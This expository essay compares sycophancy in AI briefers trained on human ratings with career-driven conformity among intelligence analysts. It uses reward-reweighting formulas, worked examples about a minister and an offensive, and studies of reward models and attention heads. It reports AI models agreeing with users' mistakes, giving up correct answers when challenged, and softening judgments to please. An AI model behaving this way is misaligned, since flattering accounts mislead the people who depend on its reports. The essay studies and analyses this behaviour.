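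Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than corrections when scores are measured in log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are well written and beat a correction 62 percent of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in about 56 percent of comparisons. But the fawning answers score so low that they pull the average for agreeing answers just below the average for corrections. A survey that found raters usually prefer agreement would therefore not settle whether training will push a model toward agreement or correction.

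In this account, the bias follows the user's stated view rather than one side of a debate. Even if a set of comparisons contains as many users who expect an offensive to succeed as users who expect it to fail, the reward model can still learn to favour agreement if raters lean towards the answer that backs each user. Raters may do this because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake.

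### From scores to behaviour

In the second step, training changes the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, meaning the model as it stands when reward training begins, usually after it has learned from example answers. A number called beta sets the balance. With a small beta the model stays close to where it started, and with a large one it chases reward harder. The answer to this trade-off has an exact form:

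new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(beta × reward) / Z

Z is the average of exp(beta × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. So training reweights the answers the model could already give. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however high its reward.

Shapira and colleagues then ask how much training changes the rate of a particular behaviour. Their main theorem gives the change as a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, divided by Z. The two quantities are whether an answer shows the behaviour and the answer's weight, exp(beta × reward), and the covariance is taken across the starting model's answers. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is over-represented among the answers that the reward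 favours.

The theorem holds for any measurable trait of an answer, including length, cheerfulness or hedging, not just agreement. If raters reward wording like "the offensive faces challenges" over "the offensive will very likely fail", a model can learn to hedge, softening its judgment as the analyst does, without ever endorsing the minister's opinion.

The theorem is simpler when training pressure is light and each answer either agrees with the user or corrects him. In that case, training makes the model agree more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and less often if they score lower.

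Strong pressure can break this rule, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 except for one in twenty that scores 4. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and training increases agreement when beta is 0.5. When beta is 2, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement falls. Strong pressure can also let a few very persuasive flattering answers outweigh many decent corrections.

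### A worked example

Suppose a minister asks an AI briefer for a summary and adds that he thinks his allies are finally breaking through, when the reports show that they are not. Before reward training, the model agrees with him 30 percent of the time. Raters of similar exchanges pick the agreeing summary over the correcting one 62 percent of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.5 in favor of agreeing. For simplicity, assume that every correcting answer scores 0 and every agreeing answer scores 0.5.

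With beta at 2, a correcting answer gets a weight of exp(0), or 1, and an agreeing answer gets exp(1), or about 2.72. The agreeing share becomes 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82, against 0.7 for the correcting share. Agreeing answers therefore make up 0.82 / 1.52, or 54 percent, of the model's answers after training. Raters with a fairly mild preference have turned a model that usually corrected the minister into one that agrees with him slightly more often than not.

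If the raters had leaned the other way by the same amount, the weight on agreement would have been exp(−1), about 0.37, and the model would have agreed only 14 percent of the time. Only the raters' choices differ between the two cases.

The change also depends on how often the model agrees to begin with. Shapira and colleagues show that it is proportional to the share of answers that agree multiplied by the share that correct. That product is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30 percent of the time, but about 0.02 for one that agrees 2 percent of the time. With the same raters and the same beta, the second model's rate of agreement rises from 2 percent to about 5 percent. They conclude that a model is almost immune to this effect if it is sure of its facts regardless of what the user thinks.

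That protection depends on how strongly the training optimizes for reward. The table shows how often each model agrees with the false view after training, assuming the reward gap stays at 0.5.

| Beta | Model that agreed 30% of the time at the start | Model that agreed 2% of the time at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 3% |
| 2 | 54% | 5% |
| 5 | 84% | 20% |
| 10 | 98% | 75% |

The size of beta means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the scores, so these figures illustrate the shape of the effect and don't forecast what any real model would do. They do suggest that rewarding approval would shift a briefer's answers most on questions where the same reports support several conclusions, such as whether an army is close to collapse. A model's answers to such a question already vary, and so can shift more easily. By contrast, a model is unlikely to waver about which city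 is a country's capital. Pillar made a similar observation about people when he wrote that a slight preference is enough to settle a case in which the evidence is unclear.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

The theorem does not establish how often agreement scores higher. To find out, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from the test set published by Sharma and colleagues. In some versions of the questions, the user holds a mistaken belief. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that he thinks the answer is yes but isn't sure. In other versions, the user challenges a correct answer.

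In one experiment, a model wrote 64 answers to each question under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and to correct the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest, though it had well over ten times as many weights. Agreeing answers scored higher slightly more often when the user made an outright challenge than when the user offered a tentative guess.

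On most of the questions, these reward models favoured the correction over the sycophantic answer. The worry is about the large minority of questions where they favoured the sycophantic answer.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this measurement. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and reward models may favor an encouraging or assertive style regardless of content. The researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may reflect style. That would matter to a developer trying to fix the problem, though perhaps not much to a minister reading the summary.

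*One Bias After Another* (2026) gives a second measurement with a different design, using only questions that a reward model judged correctly when no user had expressed a view. When a user suggested a wrong answer, every reward model tested sided with the user on more than 24 percent of these questions, and the worst did so on 63 percent. An attempt to remove this bias from the models' internal workings also made them less likely to agree with users who were right, or did other damage. Reward models seem to represent agreement with a mistaken user and agreement with a correct one in much the same way.

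Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This favours high-scoring answers without changing the model's weights. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N × r^(N − 1), where r is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher. With N at 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes nearly 14 times as likely to reach the user, and an answer in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

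They divided the questions into those where agreement had scored higher and those where correction had. As N grew, the model agreed with the user's mistake more often on the first set and less often on the second, as the theory predicts. Some of this was bound to happen, since the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the winning answers. But it sorted the questions using answers that a different model had been instructed to write, and picked the winners from answers written without such instructions. The result therefore shows that a gap measured on instructed answers carries over to ordinary ones.

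They also compared one publicly available model before and after reinforcement learning, and found that it agreed with users' mistakes more often afterwards. That fits the account less neatly, because if correction scores higher on most questions, the number of questions alone would suggest that agreement should fall. The rise could have come from large score gaps on a minority of questions, from rare high-scoring answers, or from something in the model's training that the test did not measure. Comparing one pair of models is not enough to tell which.

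### What the formula leaves out

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems idealise training. They assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and can represent any pattern of scores, and that training reaches the exact optimum of its trade-off between reward and staying close to the starting model. In practice, developers have finite data and limited computing power, and they stop when the results look good enough. Training can also produce answers that the reward model scores highly for reasons no rater endorsed.

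The Bradley-Terry model is an approximation too. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. The researchers show that the conclusion still holds when the errors are small. If all the choice rates lie between 10 and 90 percent, and the reward model's predictions of them are off by 2 percentage points on average, then raters who prefer agreement 62 percent of the time still produce a reward gap of at least 0.27. The researchers also construct an example in which larger errors flip the sign of the gap.

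Another simplification probably matters more for briefers. The formula treats each question separately, as though training on one question left the answers to all others unchanged. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns from users who want reassurance about their essays may affect how it replies to a minister who wants reassurance about a war, even if no rater ever saw a military briefing. The formula leaves out this effect, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is.

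Shapira and colleagues use the theory to derive a remedy, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it, but they do not train a model with this penalty.

### What later work has changed

The explanation from preference data depends on the claim that raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined that claim in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three datasets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues had analysed. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing them, and judged whether the user's claim deserved support.

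Raters preferred the more agreeable answer in all three sets, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though ties were the most common result in each. Excluding ties, they chose it about 59 percent of the time in the first two sets and 52 percent in the third. The first two figures are slightly below the 62 percent in the worked example. But much of this preference was for agreement the user had earned, such as support for an accurate factual claim.

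When the user's claim was wrong, the three sets gave different results. On mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Paid raters in the set that Sharma and colleagues had used favoured it by 3.4 points. In the third set, which sampled people in five countries to capture differing values, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. Whether raters favour false agreement depends on who is asked, what they are asked to judge, and which claims users make.

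A milder version of this explanation survives their criticism. Users are right about many things, so raters may have good reasons to reward agreement, but a model could still learn from those rewards to agree even when the user is wrong. An official with long experience of a region would be right often enough for a model to learn this habit.

A developer can also introduce the bias without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write scoring rules for desirable qualities such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rules rewarded it. The rule for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained some copies of a small model under these rules and others under rules that favoured the opposite qualities.

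For all 20 qualities, the copy trained to show the quality gave inappropriate agreement more often than its counterpart. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, as one would expect if optimisation amplifies a small bias in the reward. The difference was still modest, though, and the researchers had searched for qualities likely to produce it. When they picked 20 qualities at random, the trained copy gave inappropriate agreement more often for some and less often for others.

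Raters' choices may teach a model to agree even when the choices don't concern agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that how readily the trained model gave in to a user's challenge depended partly on which model had written the paired answers, even though the comparisons were neutral. If that result holds up, a developer could check every comparison for flattery, find none, and still pass on the habit of giving in.

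Other researchers doubt that approval is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models already defer to claims in a prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, models agree with the source more often than with the user. These models may be giving too much weight to whatever they have just read, rather than favouring the user in particular.

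These findings are compatible with the formula, which takes the model's initial tendency to agree as given and describes how training changes it. If a model already agrees with users nine times in ten, training has few corrections left to replace with agreement. With a reward gap of 0.5 and beta at 2, its rate of agreement would rise only from 90 to 96 percent. A small increase during preference training can therefore mean either that raters had little bias or that the model already agreed with users most of the time.

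## Do the two incentives work in the same way?

The reward formula describes how approval can pull a model towards a user's opinion even if the model foresees nothing. Comparing this with career fear requires an equally exact account of a person who reports to a boss, which economists had long before developers trained language models on ratings.

### An analyst paid for matching the minister

Firms want their staff to work hard at finding things out, but they often can't check the findings and may have only the supervisor's own impression to compare them with. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that judging performance this way gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. This can happen even if the supervisor isn't vain, because the firm has to reward effort somehow, and rewarding reports that match the supervisor's impression also rewards guessing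 that impression.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose an analyst and a minister both want to know how well an allied offensive is going. Zero is the result everyone expected, positive numbers mean success and negative numbers mean failure. The true result scatters around zero with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The analyst studies the evidence and arrives at a reading, w, which equals the true result plus a random error with variance 1. The minister forms his own reading, b, with a separate error of the same variance. The analyst doesn't see b, but she gets a hint of it, z, perhaps from a remark at the end of a meeting. This hint equals b plus another random error with variance 1.

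An honest analyst reports her best estimate of the truth. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, she should weight each piece of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The prior expectation of zero has a precision of 1, and so does w. The hint contains two errors, the minister's and its own, so its variance is 2 and its precision is 0.5. The precisions add up to 2.5:

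honest estimate = (w + 0.5z) / 2.5 = 0.4w + 0.2z

She gives the hint some weight because the minister has looked at the same war, so his opinion is evidence.

Now suppose her career depends on how close her report comes to the minister's reading, with a penalty that grows as the square of the distance. Her best-paid report is her best guess of b. The hint is a better guide to b than to the truth, because it contains the minister's error. If p is the weight on w and q the weight on z, the way the three readings vary together gives two equations, 2p + q = 1 and p + 3q = 2. The solution is p = 0.2 and q = 0.6:

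best-paid report = 0.2w + 0.6z

Suppose the analyst's evidence points to failure, at −2, while the minister's remark sounded hopeful, at +1. Her honest estimate is −0.6, meaning the offensive is going worse than expected. The report that would be rewarded most is +0.2, meaning the offensive is going slightly better than expected. She can arrive at that report without being ordered to and without ignoring her evidence.

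If she had picked up no hint, 0.5w would be both her best estimate of the truth and her best guess of the minister's reading, because she could not predict his error. Her honest report and her most rewarded report would then both be −1 in this example, so even an ambitious analyst would have no reason to soften hers. If the minister tells her his view, the most rewarded report repeats it, and her own evidence has no effect on what she reports.

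This hurts the minister, who already has his own reading and needs to learn about hers from the report. The table shows how uncertain he remains about the truth after combining the report with his own reading, assuming he knows how she weighs things. Without an analyst, his uncertainty would be 0.50.

| What the analyst knows of the minister's view | After an honest report | After the best-paid report |
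|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A hint | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| The view itself | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An analyst who knows the minister's view and is paid to match it tells him nothing new, so he might as well decide alone. This fits Prendergast's conclusion that the urge to conform tends to centralise decisions. Prendergast also found that a firm may do better by giving up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest.

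The analyst's agreement should also rise steadily as the minister reveals his view more clearly. If the error in the minister's hint has variance v, the report that brings the analyst the highest reward gives the hint a weight of 3 / (3 + 2v). That weight is 0.27 for a vague hint with v at 4, 0.6 for the hint in the example, and 1 for a plain statement.

### The rater in the boss's place

In approval-based training, the rater takes the supervisor's place. Raters are often crowd-workers, as Sharma and colleagues describe, though some developers now use AI models instead. Like the supervisor, raters often can't check an answer, so they compare it with their own impression. A user's opinion in the prompt takes the place of the hint, because it suggests which answer will please.

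Prendergast's worker has to work out which report pays best, whereas training moves a model toward the best-scoring answers without the model having to work them out. If answers that give the user's opinion a weight of 0.6 score better than answers that give it 0.2, the model ends up nearer 0.6. Approval-based training is most like Prendergast's case when the rater is also the user, as with thumbs-up buttons. Crowd-workers who judge somebody else's conversation may not share the opinion in the prompt, so it predicts their choices less well.

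Several writers have drawn this comparison. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), which presents a method of making models less sycophantic, does so in its title. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) likens training on human preferences to the incentives at the late Qin court in ancient China, with the reward model standing in for the ruler's will. This leads to a testable prediction that a model's answers will vary more with the wording of the prompt than with the facts.

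Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, examines sycophancy in military AI in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), which covers systems that help armed forces with targeting and other planning. He expects a sycophantic assistant to reinforce its users' biases in the short term and to make the whole organisation trust it too much in the long term. He recommends changes to the model, such as further training, but thinks that designers can never remove sycophancy completely, so armed forces must also train users and set up procedures for the cases that remain. The Dutch army is already developing its own version of ChatGPT, called DefGPT, according to the Asser Institute's notice of Kwik's article, *Digital yes-men* (2025).

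Kwik warns about how the assistant behaves and how that affects a military operation. The warning would hold even if the assistant resembled a human yes-man in no other way, so it supports a likeness in results but leaves open whether the causes are alike. Prendergast's model is more useful on causes. It predicts that if conformity comes from guessing what the judge thinks, hiding the judge's view should restore honesty.

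### What happens when the view is hidden

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run an experiment close to this one. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) began with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten assertions, half affirming the claim and half denying it. Some were bare statements. Others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", or attributed the belief or conviction to "the user".

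GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, in 150 to 200 words. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, so the worst possible score was 15.

On the researchers' measure of sycophancy, answers to questions scored close to zero and answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy also rose when a statement was framed as a belief, and rose further when it was framed as a conviction, as the worked example predicts when a minister makes his view clearer. "I believe" drew more sycophancy than "the user believes", though both reveal the same opinion and Prendergast's worker would treat them alike.

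The low score for questions is weaker evidence than it looks. A question contains no opinion, so the answer can hardly be too agreeable. A follow-up experiment was a better test because the researchers started with assertions and tried to undo their effect. In one version, a separate model rewrote the assertion as a question, and the answering model received only the question. In another, a single model rewrote the assertion and then answered, with the user's opinion still in its context. For comparison, the researchers told a model to respond "without being sycophantic".

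On the study's statistical scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy, untreated assertions scored 1.13. The plain instruction lowered this to 0.51, rewriting by the same model to 0.16, and rewriting by a separate model to −0.55. Hiding the opinion completely worked best, which fits the prediction. But rewriting also helped when the opinion stayed in view, which doesn't fit, since an analyst who has heard the minister's opinion gains nothing by turning it into a question. The models seem to have reacted to the form of the request as well as to what it revealed about the user.

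None of the 40 questions had a correct answer, so the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy. Dubois and colleagues leave open whether answers stay factual after rewriting. The effects were also modest in absolute terms, with a median score of 1 out of 15, and two of the three models graded answers that included their own. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the most sycophantic. Questions about an offensive usually have a right answer, even if nobody can check it yet, so the experiment supports only half of the prediction, that hiding the view reduces deference. Evidence on whether hiding it also brings back the honest answer has to come from other work.

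*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) also found an effect of stated certainty. It measured how far a model's agreement shifts when the wording pushes it one way and then the other, and in six models the shift grew with the user's commitment to the claim. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better, cutting sycophancy to almost nothing while the models still responded to real evidence. In the worked example, this exercise helps to separate the hint from everything else.

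### Deference to a user who cannot see the answer

The worked example also complicates the comparison. The honest analyst moves towards the minister's view as well, with a weight of 0.2, because that view is evidence. A model could likewise defer because it gives too much weight to its context, without any pull towards approval. Hiding the user's opinion would reduce deference in that case too, so the result from *Ask Don't Tell* does not distinguish between the two explanations.

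*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes a sharper test on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers gave each model factual questions along with a user's mistaken belief. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent fact-checker would see it. The model was scored only on factual correctness in both conditions, and the user's mistake shifted its answers by about the same amount. The researchers checked separately that the models could follow the instruction about who would read the answer and act on it when it was relevant.

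Prendergast's worker would behave differently, because he has no reason to imitate a supervisor who will never see the report and so can't reward a match. But training could have given the models a habit of deference that no longer depends on who is reading, just as an analyst who softens reports out of habit might soften one that only a colleague will see. The result makes it unlikely that these models were seeking this user's approval, but it doesn't settle whether they learned to defer from approval-based training.

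Other findings in the same paper favour the explanation from evidence. The models followed a wrong claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, against 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But its apparent independence was partly stubbornness, because it revised its answer for a more credible source only 27 percent of the time, against 98 percent for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions in that test were correct. However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so some of the deference is specific to the user.

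*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested older and smaller models and found a different result. Users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts such as professors, and the rate of agreement hardly changed. The analyst in the worked example behaves the same way once she has heard the minister's view and wants only to match it, since his competence makes no difference to what she should say. The later study is the better guide to today's AI briefers because it tested far more capable models. But it varied the reliability of outside sources, not the expertise of the user, so a briefer that weighs its sources sensibly might still give a minister's hunch the same weight as his expert judgment.

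### Foresight and refusal

An analyst who softens a paper has usually thought about what will happen if she doesn't. She can also refuse, as Sam Adams and the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council did. Career fear works through a person's expectations and choices, so it can fail when that person is brave, close to retirement or angry enough.

Training shapes a model before the minister types anything, so his displeasure doesn't harm it in that conversation. The model has no job to lose, so it doesn't need courage to disagree with him. This difference makes the comparison less exact, but it also removes a safeguard. In an agency of a hundred analysts, a few may refuse to soften a judgment, whereas a hundred copies of one AI briefer all have the same training.

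Human institutions also shape people in advance, which makes the two incentives slightly more alike. Leaders can promote agreeable officers and pass over awkward ones, and after some years an office may be full of people who agree without feeling any pressure to. Pillar describes managers who teach a similar lesson by demanding extra proof for unwelcome drafts. An analyst shaped in this way is more like the trained model than a frightened analyst is. She can still notice the habit and resist it, though, and a model's training does not imply that it can do the same.

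### Rewards that wait for events

In Prendergast's model, only the supervisor's opinion of the worker counts. Real careers also depend on results. The standard account of this is Bengt Holmström's theory of career concerns, whose best-known version appeared in 1999. An employer cannot see a manager's ability and has to infer it from results. A good result today therefore raises tomorrow's wage, so the manager works hard even without a bonus. This incentive is strongest early in a career, when the employer knows least about the manager's ability. The theory is about effort, not candour, but it carries over to forecasts. After an offensive fails, an analyst who predicted the failure looks more able than one who predicted success.

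This changes the worked example. Suppose half of the analyst's rewards depend on matching the minister and half on matching the truth once it comes out. Her best report is then the average of the honest estimate and the best-paid one:

report = 0.3w + 0.4z

With the same numbers as before, she reports −0.2 instead of +0.2. She still softens her report, but she no longer tells the minister that things are going well. In this example, the report has the right sign when more than a quarter of her rewards depend on the outcome.

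Events probably carry less weight than that in intelligence work. Many estimates concern things nobody ever finds out, and officials may have moved on before the rest become clear. Being wrong can also push people towards the leader's view instead of away from it. John McCone, for example, sent back the pessimistic Vietnam draft a few months after his agency's mistake over Cuba. Block (2001) argues in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* that the real problem of yes-men lies in government, because a firm that runs on flattery loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government gets very weak feedback of this kind or none.

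Block wrote from a free-market position and was answering a claim that yes-men are a failure of markets. His point about feedback applies well to an intelligence agency but less well to AI developers, whose customers may prefer an agreeable product. OpenAI withdrew its over-eager update within days, so developers do get some correction, but only when the flattery is obvious enough for people to complain.

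Most ratings come before the outcome. A rater who compares two summaries of the offensive in June can't know how the front will look in November, so they choose the one that seems better at the time. Developers can reward correctness directly where an answer can be checked at once, as in mathematics or programming, but the central judgment of an intelligence briefing seldom can be. Ratings given after the outcome would put a model in a position closer to that of an analyst with a record to defend. Approval-based training on forecasts currently gives almost no reward for being right, whereas an analyst's career gives at least some.

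### Does a deferring model still hold the right answer?

An analyst who censors herself still has the judgment she withholds. She can tell a colleague over lunch that the offensive will fail, or tell a committee two years later that she expected it to. Researchers have looked for similar withheld judgments in language models. They first have to rule out ignorance, since a model may agree with a mistake because it lacks the fact. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false, and uses only facts that the model judged correctly beforehand.

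Models do defer in this strict sense. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that models agreed with plainly wrong sums when a user endorsed them, even though they could recognise the same sums as wrong. So the knowledge exists somewhere in their weights. It is harder to find out whether the models use it at all when they agree, because their answers alone don't show this.

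A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model produces its next word. To study what happens inside the model, researchers can switch off a head and see what changes. They can also read out which answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined twelve models with publicly available weights. In every one, many of the attention heads that responded most strongly to a false statement on its own were also among those most involved when a user pressed the model to accept a falsehood. The typical overlap was about two-thirds. Switching off the shared heads in a small Google model raised its sycophancy rate from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy in judging statements went only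 from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway. After Meta updated the later training of one of its large models, sycophancy fell to a tenth of its former level, but the shared heads remained.

Switching off these heads left the model's accuracy unchanged, which shows that giving in and judging facts are separate abilities. It also suggests that the heads don't hold the model's recognition of an error, since switching them off should then have damaged that recognition. Pandey interprets them as controlling deference, not knowledge. He uses "lying" only for a measurable signal inside the model and makes no claim about intent.

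Wang and colleagues gave seven smaller models multiple-choice questions, with and without a user's wrong opinion. When the opinion was included, the models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average. The researchers then examined one of Meta's models layer by layer. Without an opinion, the model developed a clear preference for the correct answer in the middle to later layers. With the opinion, it never did, and the user's answer took over at about layer 19. On this evidence, the opinion prevents the model from reaching the right answer, rather than making it withhold an answer it has already reached.

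*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after hearing the user's opinion. In the same Meta model, information about the opinion reached the final position at about layer 12, and the model began to retrieve an answer only at layer 17. A small group of early attention heads carried the opinion, and the heads that normally fetch the correct answer then fetched the user's answer. Switching off the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and restored correct answers, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, which shows that the model still had the correct knowledge.

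Suppose the minister says the offensive is succeeding before he asks for a summary. An analyst would form her own view from the reports and then decide what to tell him. If an AI briefer works like the models in this study, the remark influences which conclusion it retrieves, so there may be no contrary judgment for anyone to uncover. The minister could still get one by asking again in a new conversation without the remark.

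When the model had already answered correctly and the user replied only "Are you sure?", however, Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a new one. That is closer to the analyst who writes that the offensive will very likely fail and then deletes it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of retreat in two small models, which abandoned between 40 and 52 percent of their correct answers after the user expressed mild doubt. The heads most involved paid particular attention to the user's words of doubt. After a challenge, adjusting these heads raised one model's accuracy from 42.6 to 53.6 percent, so some of the abandoned answers were recoverable. But the internal signal for giving in overlapped only slightly with the signals that earlier researchers had linked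 to truthfulness, which fits poorly with the idea of a single mechanism that detects the truth and hides it.

Models that reason at length before answering may fall somewhere between these cases. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that a simple program could estimate, from a reasoning model's internal state at the end of each sentence, how strongly the model leaned towards the user's wrong answer. At best, the estimates accounted for 74 percent of the variation. The lean was a matter of degree at every step, so such a model can hold a partial judgment while it reasons, as an analyst may be half persuaded by a minister she doesn't want to contradict.

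## Whose views does each pressure favour?

In the example of the offensive, the analyst has to please the minister who reads the summary. In practice, the reader and the person to please are often different people. An analyst's career may depend on a superior or on colleagues who disagree with the minister, and the raters whose choices shaped an AI briefer have probably never heard of him. Career fear and approval-based training can therefore distort the same summary in different directions.

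### The people an analyst has to please

Career fear favours the leader's policy when the leader cares about the subject and can punish the people who write about it, so the view it favours changes with the leader. Former officials have described such pressure under both President Obama and President Trump. An analyst who gave way to both would lean towards each president's policy in turn and show no consistent political slant.

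Most analysts rarely meet the leader, though. Their immediate superior writes their appraisals and decides whether a draft goes any further. In 1967 the staff who counted enemy soldiers in Vietnam worked for a general who wanted a low total. President Johnson's administration wanted to show progress, so a low total suited it too. A president looking for a reason to withdraw would have preferred a high total, but the staff would still have answered to the general.

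Colleagues exert pressure too. Several agencies have to agree on a National Intelligence Estimate, and an analyst who holds out delays everyone. Sometimes the leader dislikes the consensus. In its April 2025 memorandum, the National Intelligence Council judged that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. An analyst there who suspected otherwise would have had to argue with her colleagues, although the White House would have welcomed her view. Her fear of disagreeing with them would have worked against the leader's policy, at least until Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair.

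After an attack that nobody predicted, career fear can favour alarm. Missing a real attack may end an analyst's career, while a false alarm does her little harm. Suppose a miss would harm her nine times as much as a false alarm, and the chance of an attack is p. Her expected harm is then 9p if she stays quiet and 1 − p if she warns, so warning is safer for her whenever p is above 10 percent. A government may well want to hear about a 15 percent chance of an attack, since it also loses more from a miss than from a false alarm. Her warning becomes distorted when she calls the attack likely instead of giving the probability.

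After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been closer to a nuclear weapon than American agencies had believed. In 2002 the agencies made the opposite mistake, concluding that Iraq had weapons programmes it no longer had. Fear of a second miss may have contributed, but so may the White House's case for war. Both favoured the same conclusion, so the episode can't show how much each mattered.

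### When it pays to join the majority

In Prendergast's economic model, a supervisor compares an adviser's report with his own opinion. In models of reputation, the supervisor is more reasonable: he waits for the outcome and considers only whether the adviser seems competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers judged this way may still copy other managers' decisions and ignore what they know themselves. This protects their reputations with future employers but harms society.

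An example with invented numbers shows why. Half of a service's analysts are good and read the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time, while the other half read it correctly only 50 percent of the time. Nobody knows which kind an analyst is, not even the analyst herself, so her evidence points to the right outcome 65 percent of the time. Her superiors assume that her forecast reflects her evidence, and later compare it with events. If it was right, they raise their estimate of the chance that she is good from 50 to 62 percent, and if it was wrong, they lower it to 29 percent.

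Everyone starts out believing that the allied offensive has an 85 percent chance of success, and her evidence points to failure. Her new estimate of the chance of success is:

(0.85 × 0.35) / (0.85 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.65) = 0.75

In the terms of the American analytic standards, her evidence should lower the forecast from "very likely" to "likely". But if her superiors want a single prediction, predicting failure would be wrong three times in four and leave her with an expected standing of 37 percent, against 53 percent for predicting success. So she predicts success, as would an analyst with encouraging evidence, and the superiors learn nothing from either of them. With these numbers, following the evidence is best for an analyst's expected standing only when the general expectation of success lies between 35 and 65 percent.

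Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) reach the same conclusion in a more general model. When opinion is already concentrated on one outcome, the expert always wants to bias her report in that direction, and she can't convey any information. This is a serious problem for intelligence, because a minister most needs a warning when everybody is confident. A laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, supports part of the theory. Evaluators judged reporters by checking their reports against what happened. Reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, and also when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth, though some of the behaviour departed from the theory.

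The same arithmetic can produce an agency consensus. Suppose opinion on the offensive is evenly divided and two analysts in a row honestly predict failure. The estimated chance of success falls to 35 percent and then to 22 percent. A third analyst whose own evidence points to success can raise it only to 35 percent, so she also predicts failure, and so does everyone after her. A minister who sees ten forecasts of failure may think that ten people found evidence for it, but only the first two forecasts reveal the analyst's own evidence. Scharfstein and Stein argued that reputation produces this copying only if better managers' information is more closely correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that correlation is unnecessary except in degenerate cases, and this example doesn't assume it.

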